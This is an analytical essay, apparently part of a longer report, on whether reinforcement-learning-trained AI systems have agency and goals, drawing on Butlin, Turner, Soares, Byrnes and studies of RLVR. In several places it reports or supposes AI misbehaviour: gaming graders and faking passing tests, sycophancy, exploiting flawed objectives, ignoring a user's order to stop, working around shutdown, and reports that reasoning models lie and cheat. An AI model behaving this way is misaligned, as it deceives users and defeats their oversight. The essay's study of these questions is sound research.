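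His own objection is that the conditions are too broad. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, takes an image and assigns probabilities to 1,000 categories. In training, a procedure compared its output with the correct label and adjusted its weights. Some pattern of activity in the trained network will correlate with pictures of pandas and cause a high probability for "panda", and training will have preserved this connection because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Calling it an agent anyway would make the word useless for forecasting, since it would cover both systems that steer towards outcomes and systems that only sort what they receive.

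### Instrumental behaviour

Two features of supervised learning explain what AlexNet lacks. The feedback gives the correct output for the current image, and AlexNet's outputs don't affect which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a number that doesn't identify the best action, and the next input depends partly on what the system just did.

Butlin's contrasting example is DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games at a human level. It received the pixels on the screen, chose among the moves available to a human player, and got the change in the game score as its reward. A move can leave the score unchanged but be the only way to reach a position where the player can score heavily. To play well, DQN had to learn to make such moves, which required learning from how its outputs affected its later inputs.

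Butlin calls behaviour instrumental if the system produces an output because that output contributes to good performance over an episode of interaction, for instance by making later rewards available. On his "instrumental view", something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about how outputs change later inputs influences the process, and that the process functions to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes. DQN meets both conditions, but AlexNet meets only the first.

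The learning itself has to have this sensitivity. If a programmer gives a robot the route through a maze, every turn it makes helps it reach the exit, but the robot has learned nothing and is not an agent. Learning from reward is not enough either. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a system learns from reward as it chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payouts, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Its choice never changes the situation it faces next, so Butlin doesn't generally count such systems as agents.

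### How credit reaches an earlier action

DQN learned by a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the cumulative reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it computes the temporal difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimated value there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. A positive error means the step turned out better than estimated, so the algorithm raises Q(s, a) by a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate.

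A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. In state s1, the system can take action a3, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Or it can take action a2, which gives no reward and leads to state s2, where action a4 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and every estimate starts at 0.

Suppose the system takes a2 and then a4. The estimate for a2 stays at 0, because the action earned no reward and the estimated value of s2 is still 0. The error for a4 is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so Q(s2, a4) rises to 5. The next time the system takes a2, s2 has an estimated value of 5, so the error for a2 is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Q(s1, a2) rises to 2.25, although a2 itself has never earned a reward.

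| Episodes through s2 | Q(s1, a2) | Q(s2, a4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Limit | 9 | 10 |

If the system also tries a3 often enough, the estimate for a3 settles at 1, so the system comes to prefer a2. With γ = 0, the middle term of the formula disappears, so the estimate for a2 stays at 0 and the system prefers a3, even though its environment and rewards are the same. In this example, the system prefers a2 whenever 10γ is greater than 1, so any discount factor above 0.1 is enough. A system with γ = 0 learns from reward but gives actions no instrumental value, and Butlin's criterion excludes it.

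Other methods reach the same result in different ways. The R-Max algorithm learns tables of which state tends to follow each action and how much reward each state brings, then calculates several steps ahead. Monte Carlo control runs whole episodes and averages the total reward that followed each action in each state. It never represents which state an action led to, but those states affect the totals, which Butlin considers sufficient.

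### The stages of language-model training

Butlin applies the criterion to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM as they were after pretraining, and denies that they are agents. In pretraining, the document continues the same way whatever token the model predicts, so the model's outputs never affect its later inputs. When people later use the model to write, software adds each token it produces to its input, so choosing one word for the sake of later ones would be useful, but the model's training can't have taught it to do this. Butlin adds that a model might learn to look ahead at possible continuations to predict the next word better, but that this would not be agency either, because its purpose would not be to influence later inputs.

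A pretrained model can still produce behaviour that looks instrumental. If programmers usually read the error log before they edit a program, a model trained on their work may do the same. Butlin discusses the extreme case of a system trained by supervised learning to copy every move of a reinforcement-learning agent. He argues that the copy is not an agent, because instrumental value shaped the data it was trained on but not its own learning.

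This position is coherent, but it limits how useful the criterion is for forecasting. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another (distillation). If the first model learned to complete long tasks through reinforcement learning, the second may act almost identically in familiar situations and still have no goals by Butlin's standard. Anyone deciding whether to give the second model access to a server needs to know what it will do there. Its training history is evidence about unfamiliar situations, where it may behave differently from the first, but someone would have to test whether it does.

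Preference training on single replies is harder to classify. Suppose a user reports the crash on empty input and the model writes one reply, which a reward model scores. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, and the score comes at the end, so training can favour an opening because of the explanation it leads to. But if the whole reply counts as one output, this resembles a bandit problem. The model makes one choice and gets one reward, and the next user's question doesn't depend on that choice. Such training doesn't reward a clarifying question for leading to a better answer a turn later, although raters may like the question itself. Some developers instead train the model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected replies, which is closer to supervised learning.

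RLVR on one self-contained problem raises the same difficulty over a longer stretch of text. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer, and only the answer gets checked. An early step, such as listing the inputs that could cause the crash, isn't rewarded itself but becomes more likely because it tends to precede correct answers, so it seems instrumental. But some translation systems compare many possible sentences internally before choosing one, and Butlin says this isn't agency, because the system outputs whole sentences and doesn't select them for their effects on later inputs. If a model's reasoning is likewise internal processing and only the answer is an output, RLVR on one problem is again a bandit problem.

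Multi-step tasks with tools remove this ambiguity. The computer's output depends on the command the model ran, but the model did not write that output. A script that reproduces the crash corresponds to action a2 in the example. If developers reward the model for the final result over many such episodes, the training meets both of Butlin's conditions, however one reasonably divides the system from its environment.

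Developers usually fix a model's weights before they release it, so it stops learning in this way. Butlin holds that systems "frozen" after training are still agents, because their outputs still result from the right kind of process.

### Training without a table of values

One complication is that Butlin's examples of reinforcement learning all estimate values or learn a model of the environment, and developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which need do neither. These methods adjust the policy, meaning the probabilities of the system's actions, directly. The simplest version changes the weights θ after each action by

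Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, G is the discounted reward that followed the action, and α is the learning rate. In words, the method makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that came after it. Some variants also train a separate network to estimate values, but the basic method learns no Q-function.

In the earlier example, suppose a single number θ sets the chance of choosing a2 in s1 to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Since θ starts at 0, the chance starts at 50%. With α = 0.1, an episode through a2 has G = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and raises θ by 0.1 × 9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which raises the chance of a2 to about 61%. From the same starting point, an episode through a3 would have G = 1 and lower θ by 0.05, which would reduce the chance of a2 only to about 49%. Over many episodes the policy moves towards a2, as it did under Q-learning,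 but the system never records that a2 is worth 9.

Whether this is enough for agency depends on which of Butlin's statements is decisive. His definition requires only that information about how outputs change later inputs influence the learning. He accepts Monte Carlo control, where that influence comes entirely through the total reward, and policy-gradient training has the same kind of influence. But in discussing goals, he says that the system stores information about relationships between inputs and subsequent feedback and uses it to decide how to change. A policy-gradient method need not store this information, since it can use the reward from an episode once and discard it. The definition seems the better test, because both methods make a2 more likely for the same reason, which is the reward it makes available later. Anyone who prefers the storage requirement would have to explain why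 a record matters so much if it makes no difference to the resulting behaviour.

The simplest form of policy-gradient training for language models gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, including tokens from steps that didn't help. If the model reads an irrelevant file before producing a working repair, training makes reading that file slightly more likely too. These effects tend to average out over many attempts, but a habit that survives training may still never have been useful.

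### Forward search, reasons and desires

An agent in Butlin's minimal sense need not consider the future when it acts. Once the Q-learner has its estimates, it picks the action with the highest value for the current state. It has already connected a2 with the later reward during learning. R-Max makes this connection when it chooses, by tracing what would follow from each action. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search ahead in this way, using a model of their environment, have a further kind of agency, which can reasonably be called acting for reasons. They represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts.

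In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects that forward search amounts to goal-directed control, which is less than acting for reasons. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed control, in which an animal represents the outcomes of its actions and how valuable they are, from habitual control, in which it has learned which actions tend to bring rewards. Dung thinks reasons must be mental states that belong to the system, such as beliefs, and that acting on them may also require the ability to reflect on them and reject them. Both sides still agree on what forward search does, and it is what lets a system adapt to a new obstacle without repeated failure.

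Butlin suggested in 2022 that a language model trained on human dialogue could predict how a user would respond to each possible reply. If it could also evaluate the resulting conversations and choose its reply accordingly, it would be taking instrumental actions. Pretraining supplies the prediction but not the evaluation, which could come from reinforcement learning, for example, or from software around the model.

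Butlin has since written about language agents directly. In the abstract of "The agency in language agents", listed on PhilPeople, an index of philosophers' publications, he raises the worry that such systems may not be agents at all, since they choose their outputs by querying a language model. A set of lecture slides, *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, summarises what appears to be the same paper. According to the slides, Butlin considers a chatbot without any fine-tuning a borderline case of agency, depending on how systematically it can learn from text within its input. This is softer than his 2022 verdict. He counts chatbots trained by RLHF as agents, with the qualification that they are sensitive to instrumental value at the level of tokens and that their training covers single prompts, not whole conversations.

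Butlin also counts as agents some systems whose agency comes mainly from the software around the model. In one study, each of 25 simulated characters in a virtual town was run by a language model with stored memories, periodic reflection on them and a list of goals. One character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, so it invited others and coordinated the event. Butlin accepts these characters as agents, so a system can be an agent in his sense without reinforcement learning on long tasks.

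According to the slides, Butlin denies that the characters in the town have desires. He borrows a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, of a man in a mental state that makes him turn on every radio he can, though he sees nothing good about it. The state combines with his beliefs to produce action, but it gives him no reason to act. Butlin therefore adds two conditions for desire. The process that selects actions must be subject to a standard of how well they serve the system's objectives, and it is an open question whether a language model has acquired that function in training. The system must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent. The characters fail this second condition because their designers fixed their goals. A shared reward signal is one thing that could make desires coherent, so training one model by reinforcement on many tasks might bring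 it somewhat closer to meeting the condition.

The slides are about whether a system's interests deserve moral concern. These conditions matter little to how the system behaves, since Quinn's man will turn on the radio whether or not he really desires to.

### From reward to goal

In Butlin's sense of "goal", any system trained by reward over many steps has a goal almost by definition, since he holds that all agents, and only agents, have goals. It doesn't follow that the system's goal is reward. Butlin also says that his account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's action to be goal-directed rather than habitual. The sense that matters for risk is closer to the animal case, since it requires a system to try another route when something blocks the first.

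The small Q-learner shows how much the two senses differ. Suppose that, after training, someone blocks the way to s2, so that a2 now ends the episode with no reward. If the system's values are fixed, it keeps choosing a2 forever, even though a3 would give a reward of 1. If it is still learning, its estimate for a2 halves with each failure, from 9 to 4.5, 2.25, 1.125 and then about 0.56, and it switches to a3 only after the fourth failure. A system with forward search could switch as soon as its model included the obstacle. All three count as agents for Butlin, although the first only follows a routine.

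Whether reinforcement learning gives a system a goal is a separate question from what that goal would be. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not by default produce a system that primarily values reward. He describes reward as an event in training that strengthens whatever computations led up to it. He imagines a person who presses a button to reward an AI system each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that came before it, which are presumably about rubbish and bins. The system may later learn what the button does, but training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed, so there is no particular reason to expect the system to seize it.

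The Q-learner partly fits this picture. If someone removed the reward of 10 after training and left the values fixed, the system would still go through s2. The reward explains how it came to behave this way but plays no part in what it does now. Turner's argument is weaker where attending to the reward was itself a successful strategy during training. Suppose a coding model works out what the checker will accept on thousands of different tasks, and adjusts its work to match. This reasoning comes before a reward on almost every task, whereas knowledge about any one program helps only with that program, so training may strengthen the reasoning more consistently than anything else. Such training would produce the sort of pattern Zvi described when he gave his impression that GPT-6.2 Astra pursues what an AI grader would rate highly, though he didn't trace it to training.

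Loose wording can hide the difference between a model shaped by rewards and one that seeks them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article about legal liability for AI agents, says that one version of ChatGPT became sycophantic after it "learned that it receives rewards" for positive responses. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to how it had weighted its reward signals. That explanation requires only that training made flattering replies more likely, not that the model knew anything about rewards. A model that flatters from habit and one that flatters in order to score well would respond differently to a change of graders.

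Even when a system does learn to pursue an outcome, that outcome may not be the one its developers meant to reward, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the system often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so the failure was not simply incompetence. In another environment, the system had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests brought reward. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the system tended to gather far more than it could use. It had come to pursue an instrumental step even when that step no longer served any purpose.

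In both cases the training rewards were correct, and two different goals would have earned the same rewards. Likewise, the coding agent would earn the same reward whether its goal was to "repair the program", "make the tests pass" or "do what the user asked", as long as the tests are accurate and the user wants the program repaired. Developers therefore can't tell from the rewards alone which of these goals, if any, the agent has learned. They can narrow the possibilities by training on cases where the goals would lead to different actions, such as tasks whose tests are wrong, but only for the differences they think of.

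Arbel and colleagues make a broader claim about RLVR than Butlin does. They describe it as training in which models learn to backtrack from dead ends, try alternatives and persist, and they write that models trained extensively in this way "seem to internalize goal-pursuit itself". In their view, such models are both able and inclined to optimise over time. Butlin's criterion is that a system's outputs are produced partly because of their instrumental value, which doesn't imply a general inclination to optimise.

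A plausible argument supports them. A fixed routine is enough in the small example because the environment never changes. An agent that trains on thousands of programs, each with different faults and missing tools, can't succeed by repeating one sequence of actions. In the successful attempts, the agent kept looking for another way when the first one failed, so the reward strengthens that behavior. On this argument, variety in the training tasks matters more than their length, because a very long task that always has the same solution could still teach only a routine.

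However, the claim is weak evidence. The works that Arbel and colleagues cite for it are about how such training improves reasoning, which is a capability. How much of that capability comes from reinforcement rather than pretraining is a separate question. More importantly, every episode of RLVR begins with a task someone has set. A model that had learned to pursue its current task, and to stop when the task is withdrawn, would have earned the same rewards as one that had become inclined to finish tasks regardless. The two models would behave differently only in situations that training didn't cover, for example if a user cancelled a repair halfway through, or if the only remaining way to finish it broke a rule the user had set.

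## Whether success at long tasks requires goals

We can't tell from the rewards a system received whether it has a goal, or which one. Some researchers therefore argue from what the system can do. If completing long tasks requires goals, then any system that completes them has goals, however it was trained. METR's time horizons would then be evidence about goals after all.

Arguments of this kind have conclusions of different strengths. The most modest is that a system which succeeds at varied multi-step tasks must have a model of its environment. A stronger one is that it must at least behave as if it wants things. The strongest is that any system able to go far beyond human knowledge will be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

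### What a competent agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical proof of the modest conclusion for an environment with a finite number of states, in each of which an agent chooses among at least two actions. P is the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. These probabilities stay constant, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. A simple goal is to reach a given state, either at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form sequences, and a goal can also be a choice between sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

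The agent receives a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically. The proof assumes nothing about its training or internal design. It assumes only that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, for example, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent would. Someone who can observe only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then estimate every P with an error of at most

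√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often restarting a program clears a certain error. We ask the agent to restart it 100 times and have the error clear either at most 50 times or more than 50 times, and its first action must commit it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent commits to the likelier one. If we raise the threshold and the agent changes its choice at about 70, the chance is about 70%. More restarts give a finer estimate but make the goal deeper, which is why the estimate's error shrinks as the depth n grows. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on that error is about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, the bound is 0.1 at depth 501.

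The result does not extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent that only ever has to reach a state with its next action. It chooses perfectly, yet the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. So the need to plan for later steps, rather than success itself, forces an agent to learn how its environment works.

They also tested the method on agents that violate the main assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The world models they recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

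The theorem as it stands does not cover a coding agent, because the proof assumes that the agent observes its environment fully, and a coding agent sees only the files it opens. But the theorem makes it harder to hold that a system could succeed at many kinds of long task without any model of the world. Bender and her co-authors denied in 2021 that language models have such a model.

The theorem, however, treats the goal as an input separate from the world model, so the same agent would pursue a different outcome if someone gave it a different goal. Richens and colleagues add that they have shown only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The theorem does suggest that goals may be easy to change. An accurate world model is enough to work out good actions for any well-defined objective without new experience, so a system that has learned one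 to serve its users' goals has most of what it would need to pursue others.

### Persistence as a kind of wanting

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks that AI systems that succeed at long tasks will also have goals. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he answered people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. He replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact".

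He says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, which an observer could check. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might say it of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, even if they knew nothing about its insides. This sense of "wanting" is close to the undemanding sense of "goal".

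Soares argues that a long task in the real world involves too many surprises for a fixed plan. If each of 20 steps can turn out in three ways, a complete plan would have to cover about 3.5 billion cases (3^20). A system therefore has to respond to surprises as they come, and unless its responses keep aiming at the same outcome, it will reach a different one. Soares concludes that for a system to succeed at such tasks without wanting anything would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising.

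Soares also says that the point seems almost tautological to him, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base a forecast on it. If long tasks are those that a system can complete only by adapting to surprises, and wanting an outcome means adapting to surprises until it comes about, then whatever completes long tasks wants things by definition. One critic in the comments on the post points out that language models already fit this definition. A model asked to achieve something will suggest a method, and if an obstacle comes up, a way round it. But its user can make it pursue something else by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on AIs having wants that people can't easily control or test, and the critic accuses Soares of establishing the harmless sense of wanting and then drawing conclusions about the dangerous one.

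Another commenter describes how a system might complete a long project without wanting anything long-term. In this example, a person reviews an AI system's work every hour for six months and rates how useful that hour's actions seem for the project. The system might learn to aim only at good ratings for the next hour. Someone objected that when companies work like this, someone in the company does want the final result. That is true, but that person can be the human manager, so the AI system doesn't have to want it too.

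A defender of the post replied that wanting comes in degrees, that the title claims only a correlation, and that whether people can see and control what a system wants is a separate question. This defence works, but it removes most of the argument's relevance to risk, because by this standard METR's results show that agents increasingly want to do what the evaluators ask.

Soares goes beyond the definition to claim that a system is unlikely to end up wanting exactly what its programmers trained it for or asked of it. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, but humans came to want good food, friends and sex, and later invented contraception. Soares argues that if a capable system wants something its developers never intended, their attempt to shut it down is one more obstacle for it to get round.

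A system's success at long tasks doesn't show whether it treats shutdown this way. As with the cancelled repair, training rewards an agent for ignoring an instruction to stop only if some episodes include one and reward finishing anyway. An agent that learns to work around missing files might still generalise to working around users who say "stop", since both can keep it from finishing a task, but that is a prediction about training and needs separate evidence.

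The critic in the comments predicted instead that a system that earns high reward across a wide variety of situations is especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. On this view too, variety in training matters more than task length. A third commenter asked for predictions that could prove Soares wrong, and was 85% confident that AI could do tasks such as writing books with foreshadowing while remaining basically as tool-like as GPT-4. But the commenter couldn't say how to measure "tool-like", and someone replied that this was almost the whole disagreement.

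### Imitation and consequentialism

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of future AI systems that would learn roughly as brains do. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), written as a dialogue with a fictional optimist, he makes the much stronger prediction that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it, and will not care whether anyone lives or dies. He expects this "by default", meaning unless someone invents techniques that do not exist yet.

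Byrnes agrees with the optimist that it would be strange to expect ruthlessness from an object picked at random. But he argues that an AI system that could run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, would not be a random object, because it would keep finding actions that almost no random process would find. Something must explain how it finds them, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice.

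An AI system can get its abilities from imitative learning or from consequentialism. In imitative learning, developers train a system to predict what a skilled human would do in many situations, and the system then does it. A consequentialist system, in the sense used here, has what amounts to desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work this way. Byrnes thinks that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and that they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't.

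His argument about superintelligence then considers two cases. In the first, language models always depend mainly on imitation. He says they will then never get far beyond what humans already know, and superintelligence will come from another kind of AI that relies on consequentialism. In the second, someone finds a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, which he thinks only consequentialism could do. He expects a new kind of AI, but he thinks it hardly matters which case occurs, because both lead to ruthlessness.

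When the optimist points out that existing language models behave well, Byrnes compares them with A* search, a classic algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network. Both are called AI, but nobody would use one to predict the other, and he thinks language models are no better a guide to how a superintelligent reinforcement-learning agent will behave. The same objection applies to using GPT-3's lack of goals as evidence about every later system. It also limits his own evidence. He appeals to the experience of researchers who built reinforcement-learning agents in the 2010s and found that they ruthlessly exploited any flaw in their objective. In *Foom & Doom 2*, an earlier and longer essay, he mentions a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. A Tetris program is also very unlike a superintelligence, so the example supports him only if the two share the feature that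 caused the behaviour. He says they do, because both search for whatever actions score best.

Byrnes explains in the comments what he means by going far beyond human knowledge. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find that they had made the kind of progress humanity has made since 30,000 BC. He thinks that current language models could not do this, and that any system that could would have to keep changing its weights and have some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If the system kept whatever seemed right to it, its mistakes would build up over the centuries. It would therefore have to choose ideas by whether they worked, which is a consequentialist test. Meanwhile, human text would account for a shrinking share of what the system had learned.

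The box sets a far higher standard than any long task a company would pay for. A system could do months of useful work, with people checking its results and new human research to read, without coming close to meeting that standard. So even if every step of Byrnes's argument is right, it doesn't show that a system which succeeds at long tasks is ruthless or has goals of its own.

Commenters questioned whether the two explanations cover everything. They suggested fine-tuning models on the results of their own long reasoning, building elaborate software around them, and having them learn from surprise, as people do. Byrnes replied that training a model on its own reasoning would also reinforce its mistakes, and that a model can't learn a whole new science just from having it in its input.

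A more basic objection to the step from consequentialism to ruthlessness is that humans are consequentialist enough to have built civilisation, yet most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social instincts, such as wanting to be liked, and that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would do the same for an AI system. Without one, he argues, a rule such as "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". The human case shows that consequentialism and kindness can go together, but he disputes that developers can combine them using current methods.

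### How much reinforcement learning adds to pretraining

Whether today's models get their abilities from imitation is partly an empirical question. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes 99% of their abilities to imitation and supports the figure with a "somewhat-made-up" example. A model asked for a difficult proof might have a 10^−50 chance of being right before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after RLVR. Measured in doublings of the chance of success, pretraining contributes about 156 and the later stages about 8. That makes the share 95% rather than 99%, but the difference hardly affects his point.

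How much credit pretraining gets depends on the measure. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model cares far more about a rise in its success rate from 0.1% to 30% than about a rise from 10^−50 to 0.1%. The difference in measures also explains how Byrnes can credit pretraining with nearly everything while Zvi credits post-training with nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Pretraining may account for most of what it takes to write a proof at all, and later training for most of the recent improvement.

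Byrnes cites three studies from 2025. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained ("base") models with versions also trained with RLVR. For coding and image problems, most of the starting models had already had some further training. The study measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts.

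To see how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems. RLVR raises the chance to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 1% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%, chance of solving each problem, while the trained model almost certainly solves the first but never the second, so its average score is about 50%.

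The base models might have reached some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set, 24 of the 25 hard problems that the base model solved had at least one valid line of reasoning. They also found that the base model was already fairly likely to produce the RLVR models' solutions. They concluded that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but does not add new ones. They limited this conclusion to current methods and said that interaction with an environment over many steps, which is what long-horizon RL consists of, might change it.

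In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the benefits of reinforcement learning without any training. Their method, power sampling, samples complete answers in proportion to p^α, where p is the probability the model gives an answer and α is greater than 1. This favours answers that are already likely under the model, which differs from just picking likelier words. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer, with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers, with probability 0.2 each. The second opening is likelier, at 0.6. But with α = 2, the first has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so power sampling favours the first.

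Nobody can compute these weights for all possible answers, so the method approximates them. It generates some text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable the old and new versions are. Karan and Du report that, on three small models, the method nearly matches reinforcement learning on mathematics problems like those used in that training, and sometimes beats it on other tasks such as coding.

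Venhoff and colleagues, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), built a hybrid in which a base model writes the text and a model trained to reason determines when to trigger particular kinds of reasoning in it. They argue that if the hybrid performs like the reasoning model, the reasoning model mainly learned when to use abilities the base model already had. But they tuned the triggers to make the base model predict the reasoning model's own words, which somewhat weakens this evidence.

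*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) partly revises this picture. It compared a small base model with an RLVR version of it on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. RLVR raised the share of correct answers on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%, while power sampling did not consistently improve results. On an easier set, power sampling raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, and RLVR raised it to 84.4%.

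Next, they let the base model write the answers but replaced its word with the RLVR model's wherever the two models had different first choices. This changed about 4% of the text and raised the score to 18.4%, which gave about nine-tenths of the improvement from RLVR. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RLVR model usually did, gave about a third of the improvement. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the RLVR model solved 61.4%.

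Zhang and colleagues found that making a base model more confident in what it already prefers doesn't reproduce what RLVR does. But the base model generated about 96% of the successful text, so their result also fits the view that most of the ability was there before RLVR. Power sampling failed in their tests, but Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, describe the usual sampling procedure as needing a lot of compute and converging slowly, so a better one might do more. All these experiments also used models far smaller than frontier models.

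*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary RLVR might not teach a model to solve problems that its base model can't. If all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, there is nothing to reward. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts less than 1% of the time. The paper argues that training needs some outside structure to overcome this, and its title claims that a curriculum can provide it. If so, the limit that Yue and colleagues found comes from how developers have set up the training and may not last. Byrnes allows that his rule of thumb could fail if RLVR grows enough, and says that people should then worry more about deception.

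Even where RLVR adds little ability, it may change how a model tends to behave. A model can learn from human text both how to repair a program and how to fake a passing test. If RLVR makes faking more common, the user is worse off even though the model has learned nothing new. The effect of the word "Alright" shows how much a very small change can alter what a model does. Studies of what RLVR adds to reasoning therefore can't settle whether it makes a model more ruthless.

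### Going beyond human data

Byrnes's other premise about language models is that imitation can't take them far beyond what humans know. He credits them with deep and wide knowledge, and he accepts the optimist's remark that they can go one small step beyond existing work, as human experts do. But he denies that they could keep taking such steps indefinitely, with each new field building on the last.

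Mathematics is a good place to test this because people can check whether an answer is right. The AIME scores of Zhang and colleagues are objective, since a program marked the answers, but they don't test this because people had written the problems and already knew the solutions.

A proof of an open problem is better evidence, and how much better depends on who has checked it. A developer's announcement shows little by itself. If a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepts the proof, the formal statement is true. Independent mathematicians still have to check whether this statement is the one the developer claims to have proved, whether anyone had proved it before, and how much help people gave. Even a proof that passes all these checks could be the kind of single step that Byrnes already accepts. A long series of results that introduced new concepts and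 built on one another, all without human help, would be much harder for him to explain as imitation.

Such a series might not be reassuring. AlphaZero surpassed human players at chess and Go without learning from human games. It played against itself, and winning supplied the reward. A proof assistant can similarly reward a language model for correct proofs. If a model learned to find new proofs this way, its ability would come from those rewards rather than from imitation. Byrnes would then be wrong to expect a new kind of AI, but he would say that language models had acquired the feature he considers dangerous.

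### Whether human-like restraint would last

Some of his readers reply that these systems could keep what they had learned from people. Developers would be adding reinforcement learning to a model that already imitates human conduct, so the result might be a consequentialist with roughly human scruples. One commenter, who thinks this more likely than not, compares such a system to a good scientist or entrepreneur who pursues ambitious aims but avoids dangerous methods. The commenter points out that people interpret new experience in light of the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. Developers could also keep training the model's character for as long as they trained its skills.

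This last suggestion is directly relevant to the closed box. If a system kept learning from results alone, and each century added as much training as it had received at the start, the original training would make up only 1% of the total after 99 centuries. But if a tenth of all new training concerned character, character training would never fall below about a tenth of the total. Byrnes doubts this would be enough, because whatever determines which ideas the system keeps amounts to an objective, and he expects the system to eventually maximise it.

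*Foom & Doom 2* describes how models might lose their restraint in stages. Pretraining on human text produces a lot of decent behaviour, some bad or incoherent behaviour, and a little that only looks decent and would turn into betrayal given the opportunity. Training on human preferences removes most of the obviously bad behaviour, but it can't distinguish real decency from imitation because both get good ratings. RLVR then rewards success by whatever means, which the paper predicts will favour betrayal. As evidence, the paper cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did, though it adds that flawed training tasks, which developers can fix, caused some of this.

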